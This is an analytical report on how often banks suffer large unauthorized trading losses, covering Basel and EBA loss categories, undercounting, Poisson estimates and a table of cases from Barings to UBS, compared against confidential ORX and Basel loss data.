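# Base rates of large unauthorized trading losses at banks, and the cases nobody counted

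## What counts as an unauthorized trading loss, and how a case comes to be counted

A rogue trader is an employee who makes trades that the employer did not permit and hides them, usually with false records. An unauthorized trading loss is the money the firm loses on those trades. Banks have lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions, to rogue traders. The best-known cases are Barings in 1995 and Société Générale in 2008. The base rate of such losses is how often they occur in a defined group of banks over a defined period. Estimating it requires a definition of the event, a minimum loss (such as $100 million or $1 billion), and some idea of how many qualifying cases go uncounted.

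Suppose a trader with a $50 million limit on stock-index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a price fixed now, buys $500 million of them. To keep the excess off the risk report, the trader records a sale of the same size to a customer who does not exist, so the two trades cancel out in the bank's system. The index then falls 4 percent. The real position loses $20 million, but the fictitious one shows a $20 million gain, so the reported result is zero. Before the back office can ask the customer to confirm the sale, the trader cancels it and enters a new one. The trader then raises the real position to $2 billion to win the money back, and a further fall of 5 percent adds $100 million to the loss. The clearing house collects cash every day against the real loss, but nobody pays the bank the fictitious gain, so someone at the bank has to find the money and may ask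 why.

### The Basel category

Banks classify unauthorized trading losses using the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, a chapter of the international capital standards. The chapter covers operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events, and divides it into seven event types. One type, internal fraud, covers losses from acts that involve at least one insider and are "intended to defraud, misappropriate property or circumvent regulations, the law or company policy".

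Internal fraud includes a subcategory called "unauthorised activity", with three examples. Intentionally unreported transactions are trades that the employee keeps off the bank's books. An unauthorised transaction type is a kind of trade that the employee may not make, and it counts only "with monetary loss". Intentional mismarking is deliberately valuing a position falsely, to make a loss look smaller or a profit larger. The fictitious sale to the invented customer doesn't exactly match any of these, but it circumvents company policy, which is enough under the general definition. *Detailed loss event type classification*, the April 2003 version of the table, gives the same three examples, so the loss records that banks have kept under the scheme since then share a definition, at least on paper.

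The European Union is changing its categories. The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts detailed rules for EU banks, and its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) merges unauthorised activity with theft and fraud. Apart from bribery, the draft divides internal fraud into fraud against the bank and fraud against others, and rogue trading can fall under either. The draft's general definition of internal fraud leaves out the words about company policy, which could otherwise exclude a rogue trader who misappropriates nothing, but rogue trading still counts because the subcategories name it. Analysts who want to isolate rogue trading in European data will have to approximate, for instance by selecting frauds against the bank that also carry the business-line tag "trading and sales". The final EU regulation, which covers loss data and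 risk classification, entered into force on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026).

A bank can lose just as much on a position that its managers approved. O'Reilly's *Idiosyncratic Financial Events*, a textbook chapter on trading disasters, notes that people often discuss such disasters as rogue trading, although many came from legitimate trading that went wrong or from hedging that grew into speculation. Those losses do not count as unauthorized, however reckless the decision looks afterwards. Errors, such as typing an extra zero into an order, do not count either, because the trader did not intend them. The Basel scheme classifies data-entry mistakes separately, under execution, delivery and process management.

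Embezzlement is closer, because it too relies on false entries and weak checks. *A midnight arrest and the anatomy of a bank fraud* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes an officer of an Indian public-sector bank who allegedly took ₹16 crore (160 million rupees) over three years from dormant accounts and elderly customers' deposits, using his branch manager's password. An embezzler ends up with the money, whereas a rogue trader loses it to the counterparties and gains, if at all, through a bonus or by keeping the job. An embezzler can therefore take only what is in the accounts within reach, while a trading loss depends on the size of the position and the movement of the market, and can exceed the bank's whole capital.

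### From the act to the public record

A case passes through six stages before it appears on a public list, and cases drop out at each one. Someone makes unauthorized trades, the trades end in a loss, the loss exceeds the threshold, someone other than the trader detects it, the bank classifies it as unauthorized trading, and the public learns of it under that description.

Even the first can be disputed. If managers knew a trader was over the limit and let it pass while the desk made money, it is unclear whether the trades were unauthorized, and the trader and the bank will have opposite interests in the answer.

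The count also leaves out profitable breaches. Internal fraud in the Basel sense is a category of losses, so a trader who exceeds a limit, makes a profit and closes the position leaves nothing to record. The bank's loss database will have no entry, even if the bank dismisses the trader.

The loss threshold excludes most of the remaining cases, partly by chance. If a bank finds a hidden position and closes it at a loss of $90 million, the misconduct is the same as if it had found the position a week later and lost $110 million, but a list that starts at $100 million includes only the second case. Banks' own records use far lower thresholds. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the minimum at €20,000, which national supervisors may raise to €100,000 for larger banks. Banks record losses net of what they recover from insurers or the perpetrator, and the EBA leaves out losses that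 a bank recovers in full within five working days. All losses with one root cause form a single event, so a trader's several hundred false entries count once.

Outsiders know least about the detection stage. Rick and van den Brink point out in *Mitigating rogue-trading behavior by means of appropriate, effective operational risk management* that the rogue trader is usually socially inconspicuous and that the damage need not show in financial statements. Some cases come to light only after years, which is one reason banks must record the date an event began separately from the date they discovered it. Counts for recent years are therefore provisional, because some cases that began in those years may still be under way. In other cases, the loss enters the desk's ordinary results a little each month, and the bank mistakes it for bad trading and never opens a case file.

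After detecting a loss, the bank has to classify it. Moosa (2007), in *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk*, observes that "fraud" has no exact legal or regulatory meaning, and his table of exceptional losses shows how much labels can vary. He attributes Allied Irish Bank's 2002 loss to rogue trading and Barings' to "rogue trading and management incompetence". For the American securities firm Kidder Peabody in 1994, he lists only management incompetence, although lists of rogue traders commonly include its bond trader Joseph Jett. For NatWest Markets in 1997, he gives "mispricing of derivatives", which could describe either an honest model error or intentional mismarking. Two people counting rogue trading cases from this table could therefore differ by two. Formal rules also leave room for judgement, since under the EBA's draft an event that fits several categories goes to the most relevant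 one.

Mismarking is also hard to count, because correcting a false valuation may only move a loss from one period to another. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision calls this a timing loss, and says banks should include material ones in their loss data when the event spans more than one accounting period and gives rise to legal risk. A mismark that the bank finds and corrects within the same period may not appear in the data at all.

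Publication is the last step before a case can be counted. Larger banks must disclose annual operational loss data for the past ten years, but an annual total does not show whether a trader caused $150 million of it. A loss that the bank discovered and booked without publishing its cause is an absorbed loss. The O'Reilly chapter acknowledges that its list of trading disasters omits events that nobody reported publicly, and it describes many fund managers, family trusts and hedge funds as secretive about losses. Banks answer to supervisors and many also to shareholders, so the omission is probably smaller for them, but the chapter's remark gives no way to measure it.

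### What a count can say about a rate

The effect of these stages on a count is simple to write down. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of unauthorized trading losses above the threshold that occur each year, known or unknown, and let *p* be the probability that such a loss reaches the public record. If each case has the same chance of reaching the record, independently of the others, recorded cases arrive at the rate

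λ × *p*.

The probability *p* is the detection probability multiplied by the disclosure probability. The detection probability is the chance that anyone other than those hiding a case ever discovers it. The disclosure probability is the chance that a detected case becomes publicly known as unauthorized trading, which covers both how the bank classifies the case and whether it is published. If the detection probability is 0.8 and the disclosure probability is 0.5, *p* is 0.4. The hidden share, the fraction of cases missing from the public record for any reason, is 1 − *p*, or 60 percent in this example.

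Two hypothetical banking industries each have 50 banks and 20 years of history. In the first, large unauthorized losses occur once every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and four in five become public (*p* = 0.8). In the second, they occur four times a year on average (λ = 4) and one in ten becomes public (*p* = 0.1). Both industries average 0.4 public cases a year, or eight over the 20 years. The first has had about ten cases, two of them unknown, and the second about eighty, seventy-two of them unknown. A researcher who has only the public lists cannot tell the industries apart. Another century of the same lists would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the product of λ and *p*. To estimate λ and *p* separately, the researcher needs another kind of evidence, such as a confidential record to compare with the public one.

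In practice, *p* also varies with the size of the loss. A bank can hide $100 million in its results more easily than $5 billion, so the list of billion-dollar cases should be more complete than the list that starts at $100 million. In one statistical model of this, random truncation, a loss enters the record only if it exceeds an unobserved cut-off that varies by case.

The small number of cases adds further uncertainty. Eight recorded cases in 20 years average 0.4 a year, but the same underlying rate could produce six cases in one such period and eleven in another by chance. The Poisson interval, which treats cases as independent events, gives the range of underlying rates compatible with the observed count. At the lower limit, eight or more cases would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper limit, eight or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For a count of eight,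 these limits are about 3.5 and 15.8 expected cases per 20 years, or between one case in six years and one in 15 months. Over the 1,000 bank-years of the invented industry (50 banks times 20 years), that is a chance of between 0.35 and 1.6 percent per bank per year.

This interval covers only the rate of recorded cases, λ*p*, and excludes hidden ones. In the second industry, the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.79 cases a year, so even its upper end is about a fifth of the true rate of 4. The interval also assumes that cases are independent, but a market crash can expose several hidden positions in the same month, and a scandal at one bank can prompt audits at all the others. When cases cluster this way, the interval is too narrow.

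### Misconduct and large losses

The rate of large losses also differs from the rate of unauthorized trading, so rare losses do not imply that misconduct is rare. Moosa reproduces a Basel Committee assessment in which internal fraud is a low-frequency, high-severity event, both overall and in trading and sales. When the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the EBA's predecessor, consulted on guidelines for trading activities, a respondent called rogue trading "comparatively rare". CEBS replied that it had deliberately concentrated on rogue trading as an important driver of operational risk in that area.

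Unauthorized trading can be far more common than the large losses it causes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a trader makes an unauthorized bet that wins or loses $1 million with equal odds, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops after a win. Any win recovers all earlier losses and leaves a profit of $1 million. The total loss exceeds $100 million only after seven straight losses, which have a 1 in 128 chance and bring it to $127 million. If the bank discovers the trader at that point, then for every large loss there are on average 127 episodes of the same misconduct that ended in a small profit and left no loss to record. At this ratio, 0.4 large losses a year would correspond to about 51 episodes of unauthorized trading a year.

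The ratio depends on the bank's controls as much as on its traders. Suppose a new daily check catches every trader after the fourth losing bet. One episode in 16 then ends in a $15 million loss, and the number of cases above $100 million falls to zero, although just as many traders break the rules as before.

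## The public record of large cases

Eight banks are publicly known to have lost more than $100 million each to rogue traders between 1995 and 2025. Four of them lost more than $1 billion: Barings and Daiwa in 1995, Société Générale in 2008 and UBS in 2011. A fifth, the French savings bank group Caisse d'Epargne, lost €750 million in 2008, which is just above or below $1 billion depending on the exchange rate.

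These counts include only cases in which a bank or banking group lost its own money on trades that the employee was not permitted to make, and in which the loss exceeded the threshold before any recoveries and without adjustment for inflation. A criminal court convicted the trader in all eight cases, which is strong evidence that the trades were unauthorized. However, the list therefore depends on prosecutors and probably leaves out losses that banks absorbed without a prosecution.

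### The cases

The table also includes cases that fail one part of the narrow rule, and a few from before 1995. The year listed for each case is when the loss became public.

| Year | Institution | Trader | Loss, original currency | Loss in dollars | Market | Bank? | In narrow count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Drysdale Government Securities | David Heuwetter | $270m | $270m | US government bonds | No, bond dealer | No |
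| 1987 | Merrill Lynch | Howard Rubin | $280m to $380m | $280m to $380m | Mortgage securities | No, securities firm | No |
| 1994 | Codelco | Juan Pablo Dávila | $207m to $280m | $207m to $280m | Metal futures | No, mining company | No |
| 1994 | Kidder Peabody | Joseph Jett | $75m to $350m | $75m to $350m | US Treasury bonds | No, securities firm | No |
| 1995 | Barings | Nick Leeson | £827m | $1.3bn | Nikkei index futures | Yes | Yes |
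| 1995 | Daiwa | Toshihide Iguchi | $1.1bn | $1.1bn | US Treasury bonds | Yes | Yes |
| 1996 | Sumitomo Corporation | Yasuo Hamanaka | $2.6bn | $2.6bn | Copper | No, trading company | No |
| 1996 | Morgan Grenfell | Peter Young | £400m | $340m to $660m | Shares | Bank-owned fund manager | No, clients' funds |
| 1997 | NatWest Markets | Kyriacos Papouis | £90m | $150m | Interest-rate options | Yes | No, mispricing |
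| 2002 | Allfirst (Allied Irish Banks) | John Rusnak | $691m | $691m | Currency options | Yes | Yes |
| 2004 | National Australia Bank | Luke Duffy and three others | A$360m | $326m | Currency options | Yes | Yes |
| 2004 | China Aviation Oil | Chen Jiulin | $550m | $550m | Oil futures and options | No, fuel company | No |
| 2005 | State Reserves Bureau, China | Liu Qibing | $200m | $200m | Copper futures | No, state agency | No |
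| 2007 | Calyon | Richard Bierbaum | $350m | $350m | Credit derivatives | Yes | No, unclear |
| 2007 | Bank of Montreal | David Lee | C$680m | $640m | Natural gas derivatives | Yes | No, mismarking |
| 2007 | WestLB | Friedhelm Breuers | €600m | $820m | Shares | Yes | No, unclear |
| 2008 | Société Générale | Jérôme Kerviel | €4.9bn | $6.9bn | European index futures | Yes | Yes |
| 2008 | MF Global | Evan Dooley | $140m | $140m | Wheat futures | No, broker | No |
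| 2008 | Morgan Stanley | Matt Piper | $120m | $120m | Credit-index options | Yes, from September 2008 | No, mismarking |
| 2008 | Caisse d'Epargne | Boris Picano-Nacci | €750m | $0.98bn to $1.10bn | Derivatives | Yes | Yes |
| 2011 | UBS | Kweku Adoboli | $2.3bn | $2.3bn | Index futures | Yes | Yes |
| 2012 | JPMorgan | Bruno Iksil and others | $6.2bn | $6.2bn | Credit derivatives | Yes | No, mismarking |
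| 2012 | Goldman Sachs (loss in 2007) | Matthew Taylor | $118m | $118m | S&P 500 futures | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | Petro-Diamond Singapore | Wang Xingchen | $360m | $360m | Oil derivatives | No, trading company | No |

Since 2012, general lists of trading losses have grown quickly, but most of the additions are funds and companies that lost money on their own strategies. The investment firm Archegos lost $10 billion in 2021, and the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in 2026 on leveraged trades in AI-related shares. Among banks, BNP Paribas lost €160 million on structured products in 2016, and Natixis lost €260 million on equity derivatives in 2018. None of these losses is listed as unauthorized. The only likely rogue trading case in the table after 2012 is Petro-Diamond, which isn't a bank.

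The table leaves out four earlier bank losses that are hard to classify. Dexia in 2001, Hypo Alpe-Adria in 2004 and the Swedish HQ Bank in 2010 each lost more than $100 million in trading, but the lists don't show that an employee broke a limit. Riječka Banka in Croatia lost almost exactly $100 million on currencies in 2002, so a small revision could move it across the $100 million threshold.

### The compilation by Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch

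The closest thing to an academic register of these losses is a table in *Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2019), an article on traders who break rules together. The table lists 17 episodes from 1982 to 2012 and gives a dollar loss for 16 of them. Rafeld and colleagues combined three earlier works on rogue traders, by Hornuf and Haas, by Skyrm and by Wexler, with their own research. Their note on the table gives no minimum loss or search procedure, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing case was excluded or overlooked.

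The table's title limits it to banks, but it includes Sumitomo, Codelco, China Aviation Oil and the hedge fund Amaranth, which lost $6.6 billion on natural gas in 2006. It also includes the manipulation of LIBOR, which was misconduct but not an unauthorized trading loss. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate that banks set through their own daily submissions, and traders pushed it in directions that suited their positions. Rafeld and colleagues say that nobody can quantify the resulting loss exactly.

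Fifteen of the 16 episodes with a dollar figure exceed $100 million. Removing the non-bank firms, along with the Morgan Grenfell funds and JPMorgan, leaves seven of the eight cases in the narrow count. Rafeld and colleagues omit the eighth, Goldman Sachs, as well as Calyon and Bank of Montreal. The omission of Goldman Sachs, at $118 million, suggests that a list of prominent cases becomes less complete near the lower threshold.

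They also describe a typical rogue trader as causing more than $1.5 billion of damage. The mean of their 16 losses is about $1.9 billion, but the median is only about $0.8 billion, because four losses above $2.5 billion raise the mean. Both figures come from scandals large enough to attract writers, so the typical unauthorized loss at a bank is almost certainly much smaller.

Even within the narrow count, a few cases account for most of the losses. Rafeld's dissertation, *Essays on rogue traders and collusive rogue trading*, puts the combined losses of Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli at $10.5 billion, about three quarters of the total for all eight cases. Rafeld worked from published investigation reports, academic research and news coverage.

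The quality of the underlying documents varies. A consultancy and a law firm investigated the Allfirst case for the boards and reported in March 2002. The Australian banking supervisor wrote its own report on National Australia Bank, and a US Senate committee and the British regulator both investigated JPMorgan. Several of the excluded cases, such as Calyon, are much less well documented, which is partly why their status is unclear.

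### Disagreements about amounts

Most disagreements about the size of a loss don't affect the count. Euromoney's *Rogue trader scandals* puts Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss at $6 billion and GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts it at $6.9 billion, while converting at the average exchange rate for 2008 gives about $7.2 billion. National Australia Bank first estimated its loss at A$180 million and doubled the figure after revaluing the portfolio, according to Rafeld and colleagues; both amounts are above $100 million.

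The number of cases above $1 billion is four or five, depending on the exchange rate used for the €750 million loss at Caisse d'Epargne. Rafeld and colleagues put the loss at $0.98 billion and say they convert at the average rate for the year of detection. The average for 2008 was about $1.47 per euro, which would make the loss $1.10 billion. If they started from €750 million, their figure implies a rate of $1.31, while their figure for Société Générale, from the same year, implies $1.41.

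The disagreement over Kidder Peabody is harder to resolve because the sources measure different things. The textbook chapter *Risk Management Mistakes to Avoid* puts the loss from Joseph Jett's trading at $350 million, while Rafeld and colleagues put it at $80 million. Jett entered "recons", transactions that reassemble a government bond from its separately traded interest and principal payments. The law firm WilmerHale (2008) explains that Kidder's system recognized a profit on any recon due to settle more than one business day ahead. This profit was an accounting artefact that would disappear by the settlement date, so Jett repeatedly extended the transactions.

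Kidder therefore had to write off about $350 million in false profits, while its actual trading loss was about $75 million to $80 million. The write-off hurt Kidder's accounts as much as a $350 million trading loss would have, but no counterparty received that money. A count based on trading losses would exclude Kidder because its loss was below the $100 million threshold. Kidder would be included only if the count covered both securities firms and false profits.

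### How the rules move the count

Counting all firms instead of only banks adds Sumitomo to the losses above $1 billion. At the lower threshold, it adds Sumitomo, China Aviation Oil, the State Reserves Bureau, MF Global and Petro-Diamond, for a total of 13 cases since 1995. We can learn little about banks from the extra cases. They also make the rate hard to interpret, because nobody has a list of all the mining companies, fuel importers and state agencies that trade derivatives and could have had such a loss.

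The count also depends on the definition of "bank". Goldman Sachs was a securities firm when Taylor made his trades in 2007 and became a bank holding company the following year. The case qualifies because Goldman was a banking group by the time it became public. An analyst who classified firms by their status on the day of the trade would exclude it, and one who included all securities firms would also have to consider Merrill Lynch in 1987.

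Mismarking has a larger effect on the count. The Basel scheme treats it as unauthorized activity, but a trader can mismark a position that the bank allowed, in which case the false value hides the loss without causing it. Including such cases adds Bank of Montreal, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, along with NatWest if its mispriced options were mismarked on purpose. With all four, the number of losses above $100 million rises from eight to 12. Merrill Lynch, where the trader Alexis Stenfors mismarked positions until 2009, is another candidate, but Rafeld and colleagues do not list it and its loss is too uncertain to add.

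The JPMorgan case shows why mismarking is contentious. The bank had approved a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default, to protect it against a downturn. According to Rafeld and colleagues, in the first quarter of 2012 the traders tripled the portfolio's nominal size from $51 billion to $157 billion and overstated its value as losses mounted. Unwinding it cost $6.2 billion. Rafeld and colleagues also argue that managers knew of the losses and tolerated the concealment, and they call the case "collusive rogue trading", in which traders act together with colleagues, supervisors or executives. But if supervisors accepted the positions, it is difficult to call the trades unauthorized, even if the traders mismarked them, so the case belongs in the Basel category and outside the narrow count.

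The case of the Austrian bank BAWAG raises the same problem at a more senior level. Around 2000, the bank lost about €1.4 billion ($1.3 billion) through an outside investment manager whom its chief executive supported. Hidden speculation by the head of a bank differs from an employee evading the bank's controls, though it may be worse than anything a trader can do.

Recoveries can reduce a loss below the threshold for inclusion in a count. *Rogue Trading at Lloyds Bank International, 1974* (Schenk, 2017) uses the bank's archives to reconstruct the losses of Marc Colombo, a currency dealer in the Lugano branch. The case is outside the period but unusually well documented. The gross loss was £33.5 million. An insurer paid £5 million, and the bank could claim about £12 million in tax relief, at 52 percent on £23 million of the loss. That left about £16.5 million, roughly half the gross figure.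 If insurance and tax relief reduced a modern loss of $180 million in the same proportion, the bank's net loss would be $89 million, and a count based on that figure would miss the case.

Court orders against traders are a poor guide to how much banks recover. One court ordered Rusnak to repay the full $691 million to Allfirst, and another ordered Kerviel to repay the whole loss to Société Générale. GlobalCapital calculated that this would take Kerviel 49,000 years on his salary at the time, and an appeal court later cut the sum to €1 million. Subtracting court-ordered repayments from losses, instead of the money banks received, would erase two of the largest bank cases from the record.

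Inflation has the opposite effect from most of these choices, because it makes a fixed threshold easier to cross every year. A billion dollars in 2025 bought about as much as $470 million did in 1995. If the threshold is $1 billion in 2025 money, the count rises to six, because Allfirst's loss comes to about $1.2 billion and Caisse d'Epargne's qualifies at any of the exchange rates. If the lower threshold is $100 million in 1995 money, it equals about $136 million in 2007 money, and Goldman Sachs no longer qualifies.

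Adjusting for inflation makes a much larger difference for older cases. Colombo's loss was about $78 million in 1974, or about $330 million in 2007 dollars. Currency dealers lost ¥9.7 billion at Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank in Singapore in 1982 and ¥11.5 billion at Fuji Bank in New York in 1984. These losses were about $39 million and $48 million at the exchange rates of the time, but both exceed $100 million in 2025 dollars. Lists with a nominal threshold of $100 million will often omit such cases, so adjusting the listed amounts for inflation is not enough to convert those lists to a real threshold.

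The next table shows how changing one rule at a time affects the annual rate for 1995 to 2025, with 95 percent Poisson intervals. The rates are for the whole industry, not an individual bank or trader, and are not corrected for missing cases.

| Rule | Above $1bn | Rate per year | Above $100m | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 4 | 0.13 (0.035–0.33) | 8 | 0.26 (0.11–0.51) |
| Caisse d'Epargne at $1.10bn | 5 | 0.16 (0.052–0.38) | 8 | 0.26 (0.11–0.51) |
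| Add mismarked or mispriced bank positions | 5 | 0.16 (0.052–0.38) | 12 | 0.39 (0.20–0.68) |
| Add Calyon, WestLB and Morgan Grenfell | 4 | 0.13 (0.035–0.33) | 11 | 0.35 (0.18–0.63) |
| Add firms that are not banks | 5 | 0.16 (0.052–0.38) | 13 | 0.42 (0.22–0.72) |
| All four changes together | 7 | 0.23 (0.091–0.47) | 20 | 0.65 (0.39–1.00) |
| Threshold in 2025 dollars | 6 | 0.19 (0.071–0.42) | Not known | Not known |

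The counting rules matter more at the lower threshold. Above $1 billion, the most generous combination of rules less than doubles the count, and the resulting rate of 0.23 is still inside the interval for the narrow count. Above $100 million, it multiplies the count by two and a half, and the resulting rate of 0.65 is outside the corresponding interval. At that threshold, two analysts using the same newspapers could disagree by more than the statistical uncertainty either would report.

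### The choice of starting year

The narrow count gives 0.13 cases a year above $1 billion, or about one every eight years. That rate depends heavily on starting in 1995, when two of the four cases became public. Starting in 1996 would exclude both.

| Period | Above $1bn | Rate per year | Above $100m | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2025 (31 years) | 4 | 0.13 (0.035–0.33) | 8 | 0.26 (0.11–0.51) |
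| 1996–2025 (30 years) | 2 | 0.07 (0.008–0.24) | 6 | 0.20 (0.07–0.44) |
| 1980–2025 (46 years) | 4 | 0.09 (0.024–0.22) | 8 | 0.17 (0.08–0.34) |

Histories of rogue trading often begin with Barings because it made the subject famous, and that choice biases the rate. Suppose cases occur at a true rate of λ a year and an analyst starts the clock at one of them, then watches for *T* years. The expected count is the case that started the clock plus λ*T* later ones. Dividing by *T* gives an expected estimate of

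λ + 1/*T*.

Over 31 years, counting the case that begins the period biases the estimate upward by 0.03 cases a year, a quarter of the estimate of 0.13. Leaving that case out removes the bias. Barings collapsed in February 1995, and three cases above $1 billion followed in the nearly 31 years to the end of 2025, or about 0.10 a year.

Starting the count in 1980 avoids choosing the period around a scandal and lowers the rate to 0.09, or 0.11 with Caisse d'Epargne. These compilations list no bank case above $100 million, in the money of the time, from 1980 to 1994, so the longer period adds 15 years and no cases. The absence of cases may be partly real, since banks traded far fewer derivatives in 1980 than in 2007. It is also partly a result of the nominal threshold, as the two Japanese banks show, and older cases may be harder to find. The rate from 1980 is therefore more likely than the rate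 from 1995 to be too low, at least at the lower threshold.

The count also changes if cases are dated by when the trading began. Rafeld and colleagues put the time to detection at 12 years for Daiwa and two and a half years for Barings, so both traders started before 1995. Only two of the four frauds above $1 billion began within the 1995–2025 window, but all four began after 1980. The longer window is more robust here because its count is the same whether cases are dated by start or by detection.

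The rate may also not have been constant. By the date of the loss, all eight narrow cases fall in the 17 years from 1995 to 2011, and none in the 14 years from 2012 to 2025. If eight independent cases were scattered at random over the 31 years, the chance that all would fall in the first 17 would be (17/31)⁸, or about 0.8 percent. For the four cases above $1 billion, the chance is about 9 percent, which is only weak evidence that the rate changed.

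Banks may have improved their controls after 2008 and 2011, or traded less on their own account. But the calculation exaggerates the case for a decline, because people could see the break at 2011 before they calculated the odds, and because cases cluster in turbulent markets, as those at Société Générale and Caisse d'Epargne did in 2008. Losses can also take years to become public, about five in the case of Goldman Sachs, so the latest years of the record are the least complete. JPMorgan's 2012 loss, if counted, would interrupt the period without large cases.

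If the break is real, the overall rate of 0.26 a year is too low for the earlier period and too high for the later one. The eight cases from 1995 to 2011 give a rate of 0.47 a year, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.93. At either threshold, the observed rate for 2012 to 2025 is zero, and the upper end of the interval is 0.26 recorded cases a year.

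## Loss data that banks report in confidence

A bank that loses $150 million on a hidden position may never tell the public why, but it normally records the loss internally with a date, an amount and a cause. Some banks pool these records anonymously, and supervisors have also collected them, so the data can include losses that no newspaper reported. But neither the banks' largest data pool nor the Basel Committee has published a count of unauthorized trading losses above $100 million. Their published totals set an upper limit on that number for one group of banks, and researchers have used the data to measure how long internal fraud stays hidden.

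### How banks pool their losses

A loss data consortium is a group of banks that pool anonymized records of their operational losses. The largest is ORX, a non-profit association founded by banks in 2002 and owned by its members. Only members can take part. They send ORX their loss records four times a year in a standard format, and ORX checks the data before sharing the pooled records with all members, who can read them event by event or download them for analysis.

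Outsiders know what the records contain mainly from economists who have used them. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, studied more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks for the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks. Each record gives the region, business line, Basel event type and gross loss, as well as the dates when the event occurred and when the bank discovered it and booked the loss. It also gives the bank's size as large, medium or small, but doesn't identify the bank. Banks report voluntarily, and only booked losses of at least €20,000 qualify.

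The hypothetical trader's $120 million loss on index futures, described in the first section, would appear as one row in this database. The row would list the loss under "trading and sales" and "internal fraud", with a region and three dates, but would not include the invented customer or the cancelled trades.

The data also contain subtypes, including the Basel subcategory "unauthorised activity". A member of ORX could therefore count the events above $100 million in this subcategory within minutes. That count would be broader than the narrow count of public cases because it would include mismarking. Aldasoro and colleagues had access to the subtypes, but used this one to estimate losses from cyber incidents, which the database does not label. Their upper estimate adds unauthorised activity to hacking, theft and system failures.

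Anonymity works less well for very large losses. A record of a €4.9 billion internal fraud in Western Europe, discovered in January 2008, would identify Société Générale even without its name. A bank that had kept a large loss out of the press might worry that competitors would recognize it from the record, and under a voluntary scheme it could leave the loss out. Outsiders cannot check whether any bank has done so.

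The Risk.net article *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* reports that the pool collected 63,554 events and €21.8 billion of losses from 36 institutions in its first five years. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion. Because the membership has more than doubled, a rising number of events does not mean that losses have become more frequent. Aldasoro and colleagues adjust for this by dividing losses by the total income of the participating banks.

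Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the public summary gives no amount in euros. For 2024, ORX reported €13.8 billion, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. ORX attributes most of this fall to fewer problems with business conduct and transaction processing, which are separate categories from internal fraud, so the fall is weak evidence that rogue trading has declined since 2011.

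ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024), which non-members could buy for £1,500, breaks down losses by business line and event type. That breakdown would not isolate rogue trading unless it separated the subtypes of internal fraud, a category that also includes embezzlement and bribery.

### The Basel Committee's 2008 exercise

The most detailed public tables come from a one-off collection by supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses totalling €59.6 billion at 119 banks. The Committee had run two smaller exercises, covering 1998 to 2000 and 2001, and the United States and Japan ran national ones in 2004 and 2007. Participation in 2008 was voluntary. Most banks sent data up to the end of 2007 or March 2008, and most records date from 2002 onwards.

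As in the public record, a few large losses make up much of the total. Losses of €20,000 or more were only 1.6 percent of the events but 90 percent of the money, and the 20 largest alone made up 29.5 percent. Forty-one losses reached €100 million, but the Committee does not say how many of these came from internal fraud.

The Committee publishes annual totals for each combination of business line and event type. To calculate them, it divided each bank's losses by the number of years of reliable data the bank had supplied, then added the results. The averages in the last column are derived from the other two columns.

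| Losses of €20,000 or more | Number per year | Amount per year | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud in trading and sales | 32.2 | €145.8m | €4.5m |
| Internal fraud in retail banking | 979.4 | €198.5m | €0.2m |
| Internal fraud in all business lines | 1,374.3 | €600.5m | €0.4m |
| All causes in trading and sales | 3,129.9 | €1,324.4m | €0.4m |
| All causes in all business lines | 32,564.3 | €9,768.5m | €0.3m |

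Internal fraud on trading desks made up 2 percent of all internal fraud cases but 24 percent of the money lost to internal fraud. The 119 banks together recorded about 32 trading desk cases a year, or roughly one per bank every four years. Almost none of these can be on the public lists, which contain a handful of cases for the whole period. Some of the 32 will have been thefts or false expense claims by people who worked in trading, so the number of unauthorized trading losses was smaller by an unknown amount.

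The annual amount also limits how many of these losses can have been large. At the exchange rate that the Committee used, $100 million was about €63.3 million. If all the money lost to internal fraud in trading and sales had gone in losses of exactly that size, the number per year would have been

€145.8 million ÷ €63.3 million ≈ 2.3.

The true number must be lower, because smaller losses account for some of the total and because losses above a threshold are usually well above it. If the large losses averaged €300 million, the same total would allow at most one every two years.

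The public record for 2002 to 2007 has two cases in the narrow count, Allfirst and National Australia Bank, or one every three years. The ceiling of 2.3 a year is about seven times that rate. The comparison is rough, because the public record covers all banks and the ceiling covers only 119, but it suggests that the banks taking part in the exercise did not have dozens of large unauthorized trading losses a year that they had found, labelled correctly and kept from the public. The second hypothetical industry in the first section had four cases a year, of which only one in ten became public. Its cases would exceed the ceiling if the banks had discovered and reported them all, but not if half were still undetected.

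### The missing Société Générale loss

Société Générale announced its €4.9 billion loss in January 2008, two months before the last date the exercise covers, but the loss is almost certainly not in the data. Even averaged over ten years of records, it would have added €490 million a year to internal fraud in trading and sales, more than three times the total the Committee reports.

The totals by year support the same conclusion. The losses from all causes that banks dated to 2008 come to only €971 million. The loss could have been dated to 2007, when some of the hidden trading took place, but the 117 banks with data for that year reported €7.9 billion in total. All their other losses would then have come to about €3 billion, which would be odd given the €7.4 billion reported the year before.

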